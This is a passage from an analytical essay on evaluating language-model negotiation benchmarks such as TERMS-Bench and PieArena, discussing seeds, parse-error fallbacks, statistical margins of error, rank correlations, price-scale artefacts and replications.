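Giving every model the same interface can still favour some models. The TERMS-Bench interface shows the model how much it would gain by accepting the current offer, so the model doesn't have to do the subtraction. *PieArena*, which uses cases from a business-school course, also measures whether models calculate correctly. GPT-5.2 was 100% accurate and GPT-4.1 only 5.4%. An interface that does the arithmetic would therefore help GPT-4.1 much more than GPT-5.2.

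The limit on visible history also affects some models more than others. From the eighth round on, a model can no longer see the opening prices, but models that settle quickly never get that far. Even GLM-5.1, one of the slower models, averages about five rounds when it is the seller and makes the first offer, so the limit probably matters little. The record also leaves out a model's own earlier reasoning, so the model has to work out its plan again each round.

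### Same seeds, different negotiations

A *seed* is a number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. In TERMS-Bench, fixed seeds determine each counterpart's reservation value, stance, urgency and opening ambition. If one model negotiates with a neutral seller whose minimum price is 40, every other model negotiates with that seller too.

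The negotiations then diverge. Suppose two models are buying from this seller, and the random draw for its second response is 0.55 in both negotiations. The seller accepts if its probability of accepting exceeds the draw. One model offers 46, which gives a probability of 0.40, so the talks continue. The other offers 52, which gives 0.60, so the seller accepts. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.) The first model may later buy at 47, or it may fail to reach a deal.

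Zhang and colleagues measured this drift in feasible episodes where the tested model sells and opens. They averaged the counterpart's price in each round for each of the thirteen models. The standard deviation of these averages across models was 0.8 points in round two and 3.4 in round four, and it reached 12 by round nine. Part of the increase comes from selection, because the easy negotiations have ended by then and each model's average covers a different small set of hard ones.

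Each decision in each round needs its own random draw so that luck stays comparable for as long as possible. If the program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an extra check in one negotiation uses up a number that sets the price in the other, and the later draws no longer match. GPT-5.2's wording can also differ between negotiations. The software stores its messages and reuses them when the situation and conversation are identical, but once the tested models have written different things, GPT-5.2 has to write new replies.

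Matched seeds therefore remove the luck of meeting an easy or a difficult counterpart. Some luck in how the negotiation unfolds remains.

### When a formatting error becomes a deal

Models in TERMS-Bench must reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. If the software cannot read a reply, it makes a move for the model. It accepts the counterpart's standing offer if accepting is no worse for the model than walking away, and otherwise offers the model's reservation value.

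Suppose a buyer has a maximum of 60 and a seller has a minimum of 40. If the seller is asking 58 when the buyer's reply fails, the software buys at 58, and the model gets a tenth of the zone. If the seller is asking 62, or has not named a price yet, the software offers 60. The seller will probably accept, and the model gains nothing. The results would show a high agreement rate and a low surplus share, as if the model were too quick to close.

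If it happened in a tenth of feasible episodes, a model that normally earned 0.65 would score about 0.59. That drop is almost as large as the gap in score between third and tenth place in the published ranking.

It didn't happen in the published runs. Zhang and colleagues count each replacement as an invalid action, and the ten models with a detailed breakdown had none. The other three had at most one serious violation of any kind in 1,800 episodes. But anyone who tests a new model on the benchmark should check the number of invalid actions before interpreting the score. A safer rule would be to ask the model again, end the episode without a deal if the second reply also fails, and publish the error rate beside the score.

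Episodes can also be missing from the results. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the tested model under more time pressure than its counterpart. The results cover 600 feasible episodes for GPT-4o-mini, 578 for Grok 4.20 and 541 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude leads Grok by 0.094, but counting each missing episode as zero would cut the lead to 0.048. Zero is a harsh assumption, but if the missing episodes were mostly long and difficult, leaving them out inflates the score of the model with the most missing. Comparing the two models only on episodes that both completed would be fairer.

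*PieArena* records a deal only if the two sides' final outputs yield a verified agreement. Only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's outputs and 61.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were valid. The invalid ones often added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. Both models still reached a deal in more than 84% of their negotiations, so many of these errors evidently did not prevent one, but any that did would count as bad bargaining.

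### Structured offers against free text

Mistakes of this kind are more likely when software has to find the offers in ordinary prose. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) compared offers written in prose with offers written in a fixed format. Neither A2A, Google's standard for messages between agents, nor MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools, includes rules for bargaining. They therefore wrote a format for offers and acceptances that fits inside A2A messages, and a checker that stops messages that break the rules.

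In the main task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. Splitting both goods evenly produces a joint value of 300, while giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 400. Two models from Meta each played both sides of the negotiation, with 30 trials per condition.

| Model | Channel | Agreements out of 30 | Share of best joint value, given agreement |
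|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 27 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 30 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 30 | 0.782 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 28 | 0.761 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 30 | 0.835 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 30 | 0.828 |

Albayaydh and Zhao originally recorded agreements in 70% of Llama 3.1's free-text trials. They then repaired the software that detected acceptances and ran the trials again, which gave 27 agreements out of 30, or 90%. When they read the three remaining failures, they found that two were also agreements, bringing the total to 29. In one, the agent had stated the agreed allocation without the required word "ACCEPT", and in the other it had put the word on the wrong line. With the original 70%, small models would have seemed to fail often at reaching agreement in free text, when the software probably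 caused most of the failures.

With only 30 trials, the difference between 29 and 30 agreements could easily be due to chance. Even 30 agreements in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%. The rise in joint value for Llama 4 Scout, from 0.761 to 0.835, is less likely to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 0.04. But the structured version also gave the agents different instructions, so the format itself may not have caused the rise.

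In an auction task from the same study, Llama 4 Scout numbered the steps of its reasoning, and the software mistook the first number in the reply for its bid. The model therefore appeared to bid below its true value for the item, which was 90. After the correction, its recorded bid was exactly 90 in all 30 trials.

These errors are unfair when they depend on a model's writing habits, because a model that numbers its steps or accepts in a polite sentence loses points that a terser one keeps. A structured channel mostly avoids this, so it is better for comparing how well models set prices. If an agent will negotiate by email, however, an ambiguous acceptance is a real failure and the test should include it. In that case, someone should read a sample of the failed negotiations from every model.

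### Equal settings or best settings?

A comparison can be unfair even when every model runs with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues set reasoning effort to "xhigh" wherever they could, but each company decides what such a label means, and GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning mode. The shared limit of 16,000 tokens also favors models that reason briefly, because a model that spends 15,200 tokens on reasoning has only 800 left for its answer.

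Prompts raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts, to revise GPT-5's instructions, and GPT-5's score on 1,800 new episodes rose from 0.674 to 0.776. This score also rewards walking away from no-deal episodes, so it isn't comparable with the surplus shares above. Because tuning a prompt can raise a score this much, comparing a tuned model with an untuned one would mostly measure the tuning.

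*PieArena* reports results with and without a planning aid that has the model track the other side's aims and set goals for each round. In a job-offer case where each model played against itself, the aid almost closed the gap between Grok-3, whose joint gain rose from 0.854 to 0.962 of the normalised maximum, and GPT-5, whose gain rose from 0.960 to 0.970. But on cases with several issues, the aid lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy from 80.0% to 56.8%.

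Publishing two comparisons therefore makes sense. One uses common settings and shows what a user gets without any effort. The other tunes each model's prompt by the same amount, on episodes outside the final test, and shows what a careful developer could achieve.

A fair comparison may also need to account for what each model costs to run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the Claude Opus models were the most expensive per episode, while GLM-5.1 was much cheaper despite its long negotiations. Their estimates assume 15,200 reasoning tokens in every reply, so they reflect each model's prices and number of replies but can't show which model uses fewer tokens to reason.

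Forcing equal costs would hide the cost differences that users need to weigh against the scores. Claude's lead of 0.008 is worth 20 cents when the zone is $25 wide and $200 when it is $25,000 wide. A user with small deals should probably choose the cheaper model, while one with large deals can ignore the running costs. Publishing the measured cost next to the score lets both users decide.

### Is Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GLM-5.1?

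Results vary a lot between episodes. Claude's surplus share has a standard deviation of about 0.25 across its 1,200 feasible episodes, which gives its average a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.25/√1,200, or 0.014. GLM's margin is 0.016.

For the difference between two models, the margin *h* depends on both margins and on the correlation ρ between their results in the same episodes:

$$h=\sqrt{h_1^2+h_2^2-2\rho\,h_1h_2}$$

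If the two models' results were independent, their correlation ρ would be 0 and the difference would be 0.008 ± 0.021. But both models faced the same counterparts, and a stubborn seller is likely to lower both scores. Subtracting one model's result from the other's in each episode cancels this shared difficulty. If the correlation were 0.6, for illustration, the difference would be 0.008 ± 0.014. That range still includes zero, so there is no clear winner.

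The correlation would have to exceed about 0.87 for Claude's lead over GLM to be distinguishable from chance. At a correlation of 0.6, detecting the lead would take roughly 3,400 feasible episodes per model, or about 8,500 without pairing. Calculating the true correlation requires the results of individual episodes, because the published averages have a separate margin of error for each model. On another of the benchmark's measures, GLM leads instead, reaching 76.8% of the reference policy's result to Claude's 76.3%.

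Checking whether two models' ranges overlap, a common shortcut, can miss real differences. GLM's range (0.670 to 0.702) slightly overlaps Claude Opus 4.7's (0.646 to 0.674), but even without pairing, their difference is 0.026 ± 0.021, an interval that excludes zero.

The opposite mistake is to search a long table for any gap that passes the test. Thirteen models make 78 pairs. If all thirteen were equally good, about four of those pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level.

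### What one run leaves unmeasured

Zhang and colleagues ran each episode once per model at *temperature* zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses the next token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Replies can still vary a little because small rounding differences can change which token is most probable. The team also called every model through OpenRouter, a service that may send the same request to different computing suppliers.

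With one run, nobody can tell whether Claude lost a particular sale because it handles that kind of seller badly or because of one unlucky draw. Repeating the episode with the same program draws would show how much the model varies, and repeating it with new ones would show how much the result depends on the draws.

The ± 0.014 includes ordinary luck within negotiations, since that luck varies from one episode to the next across all 1,200. It leaves out anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a supplier changing its software halfway through the month. It also applies only to temperature zero. Many products run models at higher temperatures, where a model with a good average might occasionally make a terrible offer.

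Using the budget on new episodes was reasonable for ranking models. If 40% of the variance came from chance differences between runs of the same episode, running every episode twice would narrow the margin of error by 11%, while doubling the number of episodes would narrow it by 29%. Running a hundred of the episodes ten times each would be enough to measure the models' consistency.

### Rating models that play one another

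*PieArena* allows for the strength of each model's opponents by estimating all the models' skills together.

Its team started with 326 models and kept those that could walk away from a hopeless negotiation and complete a feasible one. A few later additions brought the total to 13. Every pair then played three cases: haggling over a single price, a licensing deal with two issues and a job offer with seven. They negotiated each case six times per role assignment, with the speaking order balanced, for a total of 36 negotiations per pair and 432 per model. The team ran the whole design both with and without the planning aid.

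The rating method works with the difference *d* between the two sides' shares of the joint gain. If model *i* gets 60% and model *j* gets 40%, then *d* = 0.2. The method assumes that

$$d\sim\mathcal N\big(g(\eta),\,\sigma^2\big),\qquad \eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\gamma x+\phi_s$$

Here θ is a model's skill, γ is the advantage of speaking first, *x* records which model did so, and φ is the advantage that a role has in case *s*. The S-shaped function *g* keeps the expected difference within bounds, and σ measures how widely results scatter around that difference. Suppose that *i* has a skill of 0.3, *j* has 0.1, and neither the role nor the speaking order matters. If *g* is the hyperbolic tangent, the expected difference is about 0.2, a 60–40 split. If *i* gains another 0.1 by speaking first, the split becomes about 65–35. A computer finds the skills and advantages that best fit all the results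 at once.

Elo ratings, used in chess, change after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result is surprising, so the order of games affects the final ratings. If two players start at 1,500 points and win one game each, with changes of up to 32 points per game, the player who won first ends on about 1,498.5 and the other on about 1,501.5. Fitting all the results together removes this effect and provides confidence intervals. Elo can also handle divided payoffs by counting a 60% share as 0.6 of a win, so the main improvements over Elo are the joint fit and the adjustments for role and speaking order.

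Adjusting for the opponent's skill would also help to correct the uneven buyers' averages in Liang and Xu's tournament.

The method has three weaknesses. It gives each model a single skill rating, so it cannot represent a model that exploits one rival and loses to everyone else. It also compares only shares, so an even split of a small joint gain counts the same as an even split of a much larger one. Finally, if talks fail and both sides get zero, the difference is zero, as it is after an even split, so a model that usually loses 60–40 could raise its rating by blocking deals. The ratings should therefore be reported with deal rates, which in *PieArena* ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok-4.1-Fast.

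### How many games does a ranking need?

Some benchmarks make bargaining part of a much longer game. Albayaydh and Zhao mention one that combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing over 50 to 60 turns. Such games test whether a model can manage its money and plan ahead, but each game takes many calls to the models and produces only one final result. The turns can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because a reckless early bid affects the turns that follow.

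Suppose ten agents play 240 four-player games. Each agent appears in 96 games, and each pair meets in about 32. If finishing places were random, an agent's average place would have a margin of error of 0.22. The difference between two agents' averages would have a margin of about 0.32, so an average of 2.3 would not be clearly better than one of 2.5. Telling them apart would take around 600 games, with seats and opponents balanced so that no agent benefits from sitting next to a reckless bidder more often than the others.

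The small-business extension of TERMS-Bench has the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues ran four sessions per model, each consisting of 50 consecutive negotiations, and treated each session as a single observation. GLM-5.1 finished with an average of $443 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $416. The difference, $26 before rounding, has a margin of error of at least $138. With that much variation, detecting a difference of this size would take about 110 unpaired sessions per model. Four sessions were enough to distinguish both models from Grok 4.20, which finished with an average of $110.

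## How can a finding about a model be told from an artefact of the scenario?

A finding about a model should hold when researchers change parts of the test that are unrelated to the model. If Claude Opus 4.6 bargains better than GPT-5.4, it should still do better when a different language model words the counterpart's messages, or when the researchers draw new hidden values. If the lead disappears after such a change, it was an artefact of the scenario.

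How well a result should hold up when the scenario changes depends on the claim. Claude's surplus share of 0.694 will change with almost any setting, because it depends on how fast the program concedes. The ranking of the models should be more stable, and so should an effect such as "models earn less when the counterpart's messages are informative". Some changes to the scenario should alter the results. For example, a model should not demand the same price from a patient buyer as from a desperate one.

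### An agent that cannot read

An easy first check is to run an agent that lacks the ability in question. If it shows the same effect as the models, the ability probably isn't the cause.

One example is the "cue penalty" in TERMS-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues define as a model's surplus share against opponent families with informative messages minus its share against those with muted ones. It is negative for all thirteen models, which looks like a reaction to the words.

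The script that concedes 1% each round cannot read, yet it has a cue penalty of −0.03. The average for the ten models with published scores by family is about −0.045.

The script's penalty must come from the random draws, which seem to have given the informative families slightly harder episodes. The script's figure is uncertain by about 0.03, and a hard draw may not lower a script's score as much as Claude's, so subtracting the script's penalty from the models' would give only a rough correction. Still, much of the models' penalty could be luck. The significance test across the thirteen models (p < 0.001) doesn't rule this out, because they all faced the same episodes and a hard draw can lower every model's score.

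A second effect has the same weakness. The Candid and Taciturn families behave mainly according to their hidden type, while the Expressive and Strategic families react more to the model's recent offers. A model that infers types well should therefore do better against Candid and Taciturn counterparts. Ten of the thirteen models did worse against them, by up to 0.029, which Zhang and colleagues call an "inference penalty". But the 1% script, which does no inference, also did worse against them, by 0.02. Expressive and Strategic counterparts have three times as much price noise, and noise in this simulator tends to move prices in the tested model's favour.

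The Candid and Taciturn families differ only in their messages. Zhang and colleagues played both with the same hidden values and random draws, so they could separate the effect of luck from the effect of reading the messages.

### Does the ranking hold in hard episodes?

Zhang and colleagues grade the difficulty of each episode using features such as the width of the zone and, when the counterpart opens, how ambitious its first price is. They leave out the tested model's own opening price because the model chooses it. In every difficulty band but the hardest, the ranking of the models correlates with the overall ranking at 0.92 to 0.96. In the hardest band the correlation is 0.62, and Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first place to fifth.

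These are rank correlations. If *d* is the number of places that a model moves between two rankings of *n* models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For thirteen models, the rank correlation is 1 − Σ*d*²/364. If the only change were Claude's fall from first to fifth, with the next four models each moving up one place, the sum would be 16 + 4 = 20 and the correlation would be 0.95. A correlation of 0.62 requires a sum of about 138, so much of the reshuffling happened elsewhere in the table. Models typically move more than three places in the hardest band and 1 to 1.5 places in the others.

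Some of that could be chance. Third and tenth place in the overall ranking are only 0.063 apart, and a single band contains far fewer episodes than the whole test. Chance also matters more in narrow zones, because one point of price is worth a tenth of the surplus when the zone is 10 wide but a fortieth when it is 40 wide.

The easier bands make the overall ranking look slightly more consistent than it is, because their own episodes count towards it. Comparing each band with the remaining bands would avoid this.

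Zhang and colleagues could test whether the models really rank differently in the hardest band by splitting its episodes into two random halves and ranking the models on each. If the two rankings agreed at 0.9, the difference would be real, and a company whose own negotiations usually have little room for a deal should choose its model by the ranking in that band. If they agreed at only 0.5, the band's results would be too noisy to rank the models.

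### What eleven models can establish

The test with Amazon prices is a more ambitious check because it changes the prices and has the model bargain over a real product. Eleven of the models played 100 episodes of each scenario type. Their rankings on the two tests have a correlation of 0.90, and Claude Opus 4.6 is first in both.

With eleven models, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 22. This could happen if one model moved four places and two neighbours elsewhere in the ranking swapped. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.97. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent, although several come from the same companies.

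The models at the top and bottom of the table also raise the correlation between the two rankings. Claude is first in both, and if GPT-4o-mini is last in both, the correlation for the other nine models is about 0.82. There is therefore good evidence that strong models stay ahead of weak ones when the prices change. The evidence is weaker for choosing between the models in sixth and eighth place, which is often the decision a buyer faces.

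Scores spread further apart on the Amazon-based variant, where models in the upper half tended to gain and those in the lower half tended to lose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models use the displayed average price while weak ones struggle with the wider range. Some of the models whose scores fell may have relied on that average too much. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus each lost about 0.1, which left them near the score of a script that always offers the displayed average.

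### The same program on another scale

Zhang and colleagues kept the counterpart program unchanged when they moved to Amazon prices. But several of its formulas measure money as a fraction of the permitted price range, and the zone is a much smaller fraction of that range than before. The program therefore behaves differently inside the zone.

In an episode with both the median price range of $1,694 and the median zone of $28.80, noise of 1% of the range would be about $17, or 59% of the zone. But the two medians may come from different episodes. The median zone is 1.7% of the median range, while the typical zone is 1.3% of its own range, which would make the noise 77% of the zone.

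The table applies the published default settings to a typical zone in each test. The seller is neutral, moderately urgent and from the Candid or Taciturn family, and the buyer has not moved.

| | Main test | Amazon-based variant |
|---|---|---|
| Zone as a share of the price range | 24.6% | 1.3% |
| Noise as a share of the zone | 4% | 77% |
| Smallest move that does not count as holding firm | 0.4 zones | 7.7 zones |
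| Round 5: seller accepts its bare minimum | 48% | 48% |
| Round 5: seller accepts an offer that gives it the whole zone | 80% | 50% |
| Round 7: seller walks away from an offer a third of a zone too low | 19% | 2% |

In the main test, a generous offer is much more likely to succeed than a stingy one. On the Amazon-based variant, the two have almost the same chance as long as they are above the seller's minimum, so a buyer gains almost nothing by being generous. Offers below the minimum are also safer than in the main test, because the seller rarely leaves over them. No sensible concession is 7.7 zones wide, so the program treats every careful bargainer as holding firm.

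The seller gives up about 26% of the remaining distance to its minimum with each counter-offer whatever the price range, but it starts much further away when the range is wide. For the headphones, with a seller's minimum of $90 and a buyer's maximum of $115 in a category where prices can go up to $1,700, a neutral seller of average ambition would open at about $775. Without noise, it would still be asking about $136 after nine more offers. A buyer who waited for an acceptable price would usually end up with nothing, whereas the same patience can capture most of the zone in the main test.

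All of this comes from arithmetic on the published formulas, and it changes how to interpret the Amazon results. The correlation of 0.90 is more impressive because the order of the models stayed largely the same even though both the game and the prices changed. The growing gap between strong and weak models is harder to explain, since it could reflect greater skill at using product information, as Zhang and colleagues propose, or just a larger reward for stubbornness.

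Their comparison of the two penalties is also doubtful. The inference penalty grew for ten of the eleven models, with a median change of −0.045, and Zhang and colleagues argue that wider price ranges make it more important to infer the counterpart's type. Noise in the sellers' offers is a simpler explanation. When a seller has just come down to the buyer's maximum, the chance that it drops to its own minimum in the next offer is 17% in the Candid and Taciturn families and 37% in the noisier Expressive and Strategic ones. In the main test both chances are practically zero. The extra noise would help models against the same families where they did better.

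The cue penalty moved the other way in all eleven models, by a median of +0.040. Zhang and colleagues count this as a replication of a weaker effect. But the average penalty in the main test was only about −0.045 among the ten models with published scores by family, so a shift of that size would leave a typical model with almost no penalty. With 200 feasible episodes spread over six families, one model's penalty has a margin of error of about 0.08, which is too wide to distinguish a small penalty from none.

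Designers can avoid most of these problems by defining noise and thresholds relative to the width of the zone instead of as percentages of the range. The counterpart would then behave the same way in a sale of headphones and a sale of houses. A designer who prefers percentages, for instance to imitate sellers who round to the nearest hundred dollars, should treat the result as a new counterpart.

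### Changing the prompt, the wording and the score

Zhang and colleagues also varied the prompt, the model that words the counterpart's messages, the tested model's role and which side opens. They conclude that the models' failures are not artefacts of any single configuration. This does not mean that the models' ranking holds across configurations. For example, models missed out on money they could have gained both as buyers and as sellers, but their ranking differed between the two roles.

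The wording matters because GPT-5.2 writes every message from the counterpart, and the model with the smallest cue penalty, GPT-5.4, is from the same company. This may be a coincidence, but models could find it easier to interpret the tone of a closely related model. If GPT-5.4 kept its small penalty when Claude or Gemini wrote the messages, the result would be a finding about GPT-5.4. If models related to the new writer had the smallest penalty instead, the result would depend on which model writes the messages and which one reads them.

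Automatic prompt tuning helped GPT-5 considerably, but the ranking of models could stay the same if tuning helped them all equally. To test whether the ranking depends on the prompt, a useful ablation would give several models the same three or four prompts, written by different people, and report how many places each model moves.

Another check is to change how the results are scored. In an extension of TERMS-Bench, the tested model plays a merchant with a resale value, costs and orders of up to 50 units, and the score is total profit over 192 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, or 71% of the feasible profit. The best fixed-concession script earned $48,776, or 50%, and GPT-4o-mini captured 20%. The ranking matches the main test, but Claude's lead is smaller. It earned 1.4 times as much profit as the best script, compared with 1.8 times as much surplus share in the main test. The finding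 that Claude beats the scripts therefore holds under both scores, but the size of its lead depends on which score is used.

Bargaining style seems to be the most stable result. Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles by their offers. For example, some models open with extreme offers and hold, some open with extreme offers and concede, and some mostly accept. No model changed style between counterpart families. Style also did not predict whether a model kept to its own limit. GLM-5.1 bargained firmly but sometimes broke its limit, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly and almost never broke its limit. However, all six counterpart families follow the same basic rules, so a counterpart built on other rules would be a harder test of whether these styles come from the models.

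### When the yardstick creates the finding

Zhang and colleagues use another ablation to explain why models fall short of the reference policy. They give the model the exact probabilities of the counterpart types, then in a separate run the actual type, and divide the shortfall into three parts:

- inference, the gain from receiving the probabilities;
- uncertainty, the further gain from learning the actual type;
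- control, whatever shortfall is left.

Control accounts for 98% of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall. This is convincing evidence of a weakness in the model, because it still earned little when it knew the other side's limit.

For Claude Opus 4.7, inference accounts for 1% and uncertainty for 130%, which leaves −31% for control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude struggles with decisions under uncertainty. The method would tend to produce that conclusion for any competent bargainer, because the reference policy isn't told the counterpart's type and a model that is told can outperform it. A buyer who learns that the seller's minimum is 40 can offer 40 or slightly more until the seller accepts, while the reference policy still has to search. The 130% shows that secret information is valuable, as it would be to a perfect bargainer. Comparing the informed model with a reference policy that is also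 told the type would show how well the model uses that information.

The reference policy may also have a scale problem. According to the published description, it considers reservation values at intervals of 50. On a price scale from 0 to 100, that would allow only 0, 50 and 100, which would be too coarse for a good standard of comparison when a typical zone is about 25 wide. The interval may be left over from a version with larger prices, and the code would show which interval produced the published percentages.

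The paper shows other signs of revision. Zhang and colleagues say they slowed the program's concessions compared with earlier settings, replaced its deadline formula and replaced a family called Truthful with one called Candid. They also give two figures for the spread of surplus shares, 3.7-fold and about 14-fold. The published scores match the 3.7-fold figure (0.694/0.189). A 14-fold spread would put the weakest model near 0.05, and that figure may also come from an earlier run.

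The copy on Zhang and colleagues' project website ranks the thirteen models in the same order. This supports the ranking, but two copies with the same results can still describe different settings. Anyone adding a new model should record the code version and rerun one or two of the original models. If Claude Opus 4.6 no longer scores about 0.69, the new model's score should not be added to the old table.

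### Two reruns of an older benchmark

Outside replications can reveal problems that a benchmark's authors miss. In 2025, two teams reran the Scoreable Games benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which several parties negotiate over a joint project. Each party has secret scores for the possible terms and will accept only a deal that meets its minimum total.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* confirmed the original findings with GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The larger open-weight models came close to the proprietary ones. Models under 10 billion parameters had trouble following the required format and giving coherent answers, so their low scores partly reflect these problems rather than poor negotiation.

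Its most damaging result was that a single agent without communication often matched a negotiating group. One possible reason is that a model can guess a sensible compromise. If a project harms fishing and one option is a compensation fund, the model may choose the fund without hearing from the fishers. Making the secret scores harder to predict from the descriptions would test this directly.

Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, agreed that the benchmark is complex but found its comparisons between models ambiguous. A task can be hard for every model without showing clearly how the models differ. Pollo and colleagues also criticised the benchmark's detection of leaked secrets and the thoroughness of its ablations.

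The two studies show that a result can be reproducible without being valid. A second team can get the same numbers from the same games and still find that they don't support the ranking or the ability that readers inferred from them. TERMS-Bench should be easy to reproduce because its rules are public, but a faithful rerun would also reproduce the scale problem and the unequal draws.

### Does the model matter more than its instructions?

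Studies can also disagree because they varied different factors. In Project Swap, a September 2026 experiment, Anthropic had employees from six offices each bring a book to give away. Claude chatted with each person for roughly five minutes about their taste in books, and an agent then traded on their behalf. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions, and the choice of model affected the outcomes more than the instructions did.

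In Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, the patience that the prompt assigned to each side explained far more of the variation than the models' capability tier did.

A competent model ought to respond when told that its profit shrinks by 60% with every round of delay, because this changes what it should accept, whereas an instruction to drive a hard bargain changes its manner. Liang and Xu's analysis also left out which company made the model, and in self-play a better model strengthens both sides, which hides much of its advantage.

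The share of variance that a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers varied it. Suppose that a better model adds 10 points to the buyer's share and that changing from low to high patience adds 30. If each setting applies in half of the negotiations, each factor contributes a quarter of its squared effect to the variance, which is 25 for the model and 225 for patience. Patience then explains 90% of the variance that the two factors explain together. If the researchers had varied patience over a narrower range, with an effect of 10 points, each factor would have explained half. Both results would be correct for the ranges tested, but they wouldn't be general facts about models and instructions.

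In Anthropic's earlier experiment, *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold participants' belongings in four parallel markets, two using only Claude Opus and two mixing Opus with Haiku, a smaller model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* gives the results for 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. On average, Opus sellers received $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. That $27 gap is about ten times the average advantage for sellers, so the bike is a poor guide to what a better model is worth.

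According to a blog post by dgallitelli, sellers in Project Deal who told their agents to bargain aggressively got $6.04 more per item, but they had also set their asking prices $26 higher before the bargaining began. After an adjustment for asking price, the advantage shrank to $0.95, which could easily be due to chance. Participants chose their own instructions, so these sellers differed from the others in more than their agents' tone. Assigning instructions at random would have removed this problem.

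The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran seems to suggest the opposite. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes there. Entrants competed by writing prompts, so differences between prompts could easily affect the results. But the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects, much as the aggressive sellers also asked for more. Comparing otherwise identical prompts with and without the warm phrases would test the effect of warmth itself.

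A single experiment could settle most of this disagreement. It would cross two models with two levels of patience and two styles of instruction, assign them at random, and play all eight combinations with the same hidden values against the same counterpart. The researchers should report how many points of surplus share each change adds or removes, because that measure does not depend on how often they used each setting.

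### Checks for a benchmark's author

The order matters, because a failure early in the list can make the later results meaningless.

1. Try to predict from the prompt alone whether a deal is possible, and remove whatever gives it away.
2. Run scripts that cannot read, infer or communicate. If they show the same effect as the models, look for its cause in the episodes.
3. Reuse the same hidden values and random draws in every condition, and change one thing at a time.
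4. Express noise, thresholds and concessions in widths of the zone. Recalculate how often the counterpart accepts and walks away whenever the price scale changes.
5. Rank the models on two random halves of the episodes. If the halves disagree, collect more episodes before interpreting any other change in the ranking.
6. Swap the role, the prompt and the model that words the messages, and publish how far each model moves.
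7. Attach a version number to every score, and rerun some of the old models after any change to the simulator.
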